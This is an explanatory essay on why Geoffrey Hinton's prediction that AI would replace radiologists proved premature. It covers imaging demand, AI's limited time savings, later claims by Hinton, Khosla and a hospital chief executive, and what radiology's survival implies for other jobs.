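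Most of the increase must therefore come from doctors ordering more scans for similar patients. In Britain, for example, the number of CT scans ordered by emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per head of population stayed level. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes the general rise in scanning to better scanners, new guidelines that call for more imaging, screening programmes and doctors' growing reluctance to take risks. It also suspects that some doctors order a scan where a physical examination or a senior colleague's opinion would be enough.

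Another possible cause is elastic demand, which means demand that grows strongly when a service becomes cheaper or faster. This happened in radiology in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT. According to Mousa, the typical wait for an X-ray report on an emergency patient who had been sent home fell from 76 hours to 38 after departments went digital. No radiologists were laid off, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice for trauma patients.

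Faster reporting probably caused some of that growth, but scanners were also getting faster and better, so nobody can say how much. Elastic demand can save jobs only if someone is willing to pay for the extra scans, and the boom did not protect radiologists for long. Diagnostic Imaging blamed the weak job market that followed on insurers' cuts to imaging payments, growing pressure to order fewer scans, and the large number of new radiologists finishing training.

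Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that AI has already started a similar boom by making imaging cheaper and faster. If so, radiologists who use AI should work measurably faster.

### Has AI made radiologists faster?

Evidence from everyday practice that AI reduces radiologists' workload is weak. Three-quarters of British radiology departments now use AI, and more than half use it to help interpret images. Of those, nearly three-quarters told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload, and one in five said it had reduced it. These are the impressions of the doctors who run the departments, not timed measurements, but the doctors would presumably notice a large saving. The college thinks software for drafting reports and other paperwork would help more, but few departments have it yet.

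According to a 2024 estimate cited by Mousa, 48% of radiologists in the United States used any AI. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, says his company's software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of reports, though he has an obvious interest in that figure.

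Controlled studies have found larger savings, notably the Swedish breast-screening trial and the test of RADAR on abdominal CT scans. But the Swedish saving came from dropping the second reader for most women, and American clinics normally use only one reader. The RADAR test measured only the reading of scans, not the phone calls and meetings that fill the rest of a radiologist's day.

American radiologists each read more cases than they used to, because caseloads have grown much faster than the number of radiologists. AI isn't necessarily the reason. Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, describes colleagues who are burning out because they have more studies to read every year and earn less for each one.

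### How much faster reading would affect jobs

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study that followed radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The British census put the share of time spent reading scans at 48% in 2025. It also found that consultants spent 6.4 hours a week on meetings where specialists discuss patients, up from about four in 2015.

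This division of time limits how many jobs faster reading could remove, though it can't explain why demand for radiologists rose. Suppose a case takes 100 minutes of a radiologist's time, including 36 minutes of reading. If software doubles the speed of reading, reading takes 18 minutes and the whole case takes 82. The same radiologists can then handle 100/82 times as many cases, so the caseload must grow by 22% to keep them all busy. If reading took no time at all, a case would take 64 minutes and the caseload would have to grow by 56%.

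| Share of time spent reading | Growth needed if reading speed doubles | Growth needed if reading takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (three hospitals, 2012) | 22% | 56% |
| 48% (Britain, 2025) | 32% | 92% |
| 90% (a hypothetical remote radiologist) | 82% | 900% |

The last column is hypothetical as long as a physician has to review each result. Medicare and Medicaid also require this review before they will pay.

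The calculation assumes that all other work grows in step with the number of cases, which is reasonable for phone calls about results but less so for teaching or staff meetings. If none of the other work grew, radiologists at the three hospitals would still have 36% of their time for reading and could read twice as many scans in that time. The caseload would then have to double, rather than grow by 22%, to keep everyone busy.

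The effect on jobs also depends on how quickly software speeds up reading. At their 2018 to 2025 growth rate, American caseloads would take about six years to grow by 22% and about 14 years to grow by 56%. If software doubled reading speed gradually over a decade, the extra scans could absorb the gain. If it did so within two years, hospitals would need fewer radiologists for a while, although the gain would probably first cover current vacancies.

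Radiologists who work remotely are more exposed. A commenter on Mousa's article objected that the 2012 study covered only hospital staff, whereas many radiologists now read scans from home and rarely speak to a patient or another doctor. If reading speed doubled, growth at the recent American rate would take nearly 19 years to absorb the time saved by someone who spends 90% of the day reading.

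## How do Hinton and others now explain the prediction, and does the case apply to other jobs?

Hinton now says his prediction was bad because it came far too early and he knew too little about what radiologists do. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans. Khosla has grown bolder since 2012 and argues that in much of medicine AI will soon do better without a doctor's help. People who study or sell AI disagree about whether radiologists' good fortune should reassure workers in other jobs.

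### How Hinton's account changed

Even before his first deadline, Hinton sometimes said the job would change rather than disappear. By early 2019 an article had quoted him as saying that radiologists would move from perceptual work, which "a highly trained pigeon" could probably do, to "far more cognitive things". In 2018 he and David Naylor, a physician and former president of the University of Toronto, published a pair of articles in the medical journal JAMA to explain deep learning to doctors. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton describes a modest use for software, which would at least measure irregular tumours consistently. Two radiologists who measure the same tumour months apart may get slightly different results, which makes its growth hard to follow.

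In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he had been talking only about image analysis and had not made that clear. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and a radiologist together to interpret most images, and radiologists to become much more efficient and more accurate.

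This is a fair defence of the capability claim, but it doesn't rescue the training advice.

In an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson on 9 July 2025 at AI for Good, a United Nations conference, Hinton said his timing had been wrong "by about a factor of three". He had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Thompson worked out that three times as long would mean 2031. Hinton replied that he did not mean exactly three, and that he would be foolish to be exact after getting it so wrong once.

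He blamed the delay partly on the conservatism of the medical profession. Naylor had warned in 2018 of "an enormous amount of inertia in the system" and of arguments over lost jobs and who gets sued if an algorithm makes a mistake.

In the 2016 video, Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, which is a claim about accuracy. By 2025 he was also describing a different prediction, that AI would do most of the reading, which depends on hospitals using it. Hospitals can take many years to adopt software that already beats radiologists in tests, so his factor of three is an estimate of how late the adoption is.

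### The June 2026 explanation

Hinton was harder on himself in the Big Technology podcast interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, dated 8 June 2026. According to the transcript, he said he had predicted that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years, and called this "a bad prediction".

One reason he gave is that demand for health care is elastic. The radiologist's time is a significant part of the cost of a scan, so if AI helps radiologists read faster, each scan costs less and doctors order more of them. The argument is sound, but it probably explains little of what has happened so far, because AI doesn't yet seem to save most radiologists much time. Elastic demand may matter more if AI starts to save them more time.

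Hinton's other explanation is that he had the wrong picture of the job. A former student with a medical degree, who "didn't particularly like people", took a radiology job in which he only interpreted scans. "He was my model for radiologist," Hinton said. This explains the training advice much better than elastic demand does, since radiologists in the three-hospital study spent only about a third of their time reading scans. However, many radiologists who work from home now have jobs like the student's.

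Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with doctors consulting radiologists on perhaps "a few very tricky cases". When the host asked whether there would be fewer or more radiologists than today, Hinton said he didn't know for sure. That is sensible, because the answer depends on how fast the number of scans grows. He expects radiologists to keep doing other things, and his example is discussing treatment with patients. This example suggests that he still has a slightly wrong idea of the job. According to a passage from Mousa that Gans quotes, radiologists mostly discuss results with the treating doctors and only occasionally with patients.

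Hinton made the famous version of the remark on stage at the conference in Toronto, but in the interview he remembered it as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement. He probably did say it at a hospital too, since he mentioned doing so both in the 2016 video and to Mukherjee.

Hinton also said that the US government had approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. The FDA's list had 1,041 AI-enabled radiology devices in February 2026, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reprinted CNN article. Not all of these interpret scans, since some sharpen images or prioritize scans for radiologists to review, but Hinton's figure is probably still far too low.

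### Khosla's later claims

Khosla's 2012 essay never mentioned radiologists, but he later singled them out. According to AuntMinnieEurope, he said in a 2017 podcast that AI would make them obsolete within five years. In a later keynote at Creative Destruction Lab, he said "radiologists are toast" and that any still practising in ten years would be "killing patients every day". DOTmed reports that he extended his timeline in this talk from five years to about 15. It also describes the 2017 claim differently, as being about some types of physician, including oncologists. If he meant radiologists, the claim had failed by 2022.

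Khosla has sometimes denied making predictions, telling Xconomy in 2017, "I call everything I write speculation, not prediction." But in a thread on X around the start of 2026, he listed his past predictions and the progress towards them. The American Bazaar quotes him as writing that in 2012 he "predicted machines will replace ~80% of what doctors do". As evidence of progress, he cited AI outperforming doctors in studies of diagnosis and empathy. Such studies measure how AI performs in a test, and are weak evidence of how much of doctors' work it has taken over.

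Khosla has also extended the 80% figure to the rest of the economy. Lutz (2025), in *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*, gives the deadline as 2030, but describes the claim both as 80% of jobs and as 80% of "high-value jobs".

Khosla made his most careful statement in an essay that JAMA published in August 2026. One of his three co-authors is Ezekiel Emanuel, who forecast in 2016 that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI working alone is likely to do five tasks, from questioning patients to managing chronic disease, better than doctors with or without AI. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start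 dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments that paired people with AI. When people alone were better than the AI, the pair did better still, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse. They suggest this decline happens because experts tend to override good advice from an algorithm, and because doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills.

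If this pattern holds for scans, requiring a radiologist to check every result could one day harm patients. But the pattern applies only where software is consistently better than the doctor, and the two have so far performed about equally on real screening mammograms. Reading scans isn't one of the essay's five tasks, and its authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Khosla also has money at stake, as an investor in OpenAI and in Curai Health, whose chief executive, Neal Khosla, is a co-author.

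### Katz and the radiologists

Mitchell Katz, who trained in internal medicine and runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a Crain's New York Business panel on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", if hospitals were ready to take on the regulators. He wanted AI to do the first reading of mammograms and X-rays and expected "major savings", according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* explains that radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging has risen. The shortage of radiologists, which seemed to refute Hinton, therefore also gives hospitals a reason to try replacing them with AI.

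Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said Katz's remarks reflected "zero understanding of radiology", according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*. Jack Brunner, who heads radiology for Los Angeles County's health department and once reported to Katz's deputy there, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports.

Seth argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that software may detect an abnormality, but a radiologist decides what it means for a patient with a particular history. He also says that without a radiologist nobody is clearly responsible for a mistake, since the companies that sell the software disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. The savings from replacing radiologists would be small, since their salaries come to less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs.

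Seth is a radiologist who works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so he has reasons to want them to keep their jobs. His point about responsibility is still good. His complaint that most programs look for only one finding is less convincing now, because RADAR appeared about five months after he made it. Seth himself thinks it "highly likely" that software will eventually be able to read scans on its own.

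David Lubarsky, another hospital executive on the panel, later said that people had misrepresented his position. He had claimed only that when a low-risk patient has an essentially negative scan, AI reads it correctly 99.97% of the time. As worded, this figure doesn't measure missed disease, since a program that called every scan normal would read 100% of the negative ones correctly. Before letting software work alone, a hospital would need to know how many abnormal scans the software calls normal.

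Katz's plan also goes further than the best evidence supports. The Swedish breast-screening trial saved time by dropping second readers, whom American clinics don't normally use. To save radiologists much time, Katz would have to let software clear some mammograms without a radiologist seeing them.

### Should other workers feel safer?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the episode shows that people worry too much about AI. In September 2026 he used it to attack Hinton's estimate of a roughly 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技. Huang misquoted Hinton as saying AI would completely replace radiologists within five years, and accused him of frightening young people away from higher education. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, though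 the national effect on applications was small.

Huang distinguishes a job's tasks, such as reading scans, from its purpose, which for a radiologist is to diagnose disease and care for patients. He says automating scan reading let hospitals handle more patients, which increased demand for radiologists. There is little evidence that AI has had this effect yet, and Huang's company profits from AI's spread. He concedes that some workers may lose tasks, income or bargaining power before new opportunities appear.

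Gans makes a more careful case for optimism by comparing radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. The canary's survival shows that the air is safe, although its death could have a cause other than gas. Radiology looked like one of the jobs most exposed to AI, so its survival should make us more confident about other jobs. Gans calls this "a very informative case", though not a perfect signal.

Radiologists' continued employment proves little about other jobs, however, because American rules on licensing, payment and liability make it hard for a hospital to do without radiologists. epocrates, an information service for doctors, makes a similar point about medicine as a whole. It notes that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that liability rules assume a human is supervising.

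Invented numbers can illustrate how much legal protection affects what we can infer from a job's survival. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI is good enough to eliminate exposed jobs. An unprotected job would have a 5% chance of surviving the decade if AI were that good, and would certainly survive if it weren't. Seeing the job survive should then lower your estimate from 50% to about 5%. But if legal protection raises the job's chance of surviving capable AI to 80%, its survival should lower your estimate only to about 44%.

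The legal barriers may exist partly because the software isn't good enough. If so, they are not a separate explanation. Regulators have allowed autonomous software for a narrow eye test, so better evidence can sometimes persuade them to allow such software. But rules can remain after the reasons for them are gone, and doctors have an interest in keeping rules that protect their jobs.

The experience of radiologists who already use AI can help separate the two explanations. The law may require a radiologist to review each result, but it doesn't set how long the review must take. If the software were reliable on most scans and the law were the only obstacle, radiologists could check its results quickly and read many more scans. Most British departments that use AI to interpret images report no such time saving, and they don't depend on American billing rules. This suggests that the software's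 limits, at least as hospitals have used it so far, also protected radiologists' jobs. But the evidence isn't decisive, because a radiologist who could be sued for missing a cancer may reread the whole scan however good the software is.

Radiologists, Gans's canary, have also faced only the software built so far, so their success up to 2026 is weak evidence about how they, or anyone else, will fare against newer software. When Gans wrote, he thought AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without someone telling it what to look for. RADAR now comes much closer to doing that for abdominal CT scans.

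### Hinton's contrast with call centres

Hinton doesn't think other workers can rely on what saved radiologists. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" in 2026 (Ma, 2025). On the Big Technology podcast he said the outcome depends on whether demand for the work is elastic, and gave call centres as a case where it isn't. People ring to complain about a bill or ask for a cheaper plan, and they won't ring much more often just because calls cost less to answer. He expects AI to replace all call-centre workers, whom he described as poorly trained and badly paid. A year earlier he had told Thompson that a few people would remain to supervise the AI.

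The podcast's host disagreed. He said that companies selling AI for customer service report that it handles simple requests, such as password resets, and leaves staff more time for difficult ones, so their average call gets longer. But if AI handles 70% of calls and the total number stays the same, the remaining calls must last more than three times as long to keep everyone employed.

Call centres are also a poor test of Hinton's theory, because demand for their services is probably less elastic than demand for radiology, and the law generally doesn't require a licensed professional to answer the phone. If call-centre jobs disappear while radiologists' jobs survive, either difference could be the reason. A better test would be a job with elastic demand and no licensing requirement. Software engineering may be one, and Huang expects engineers to thrive even if AI writes 90% of their code.
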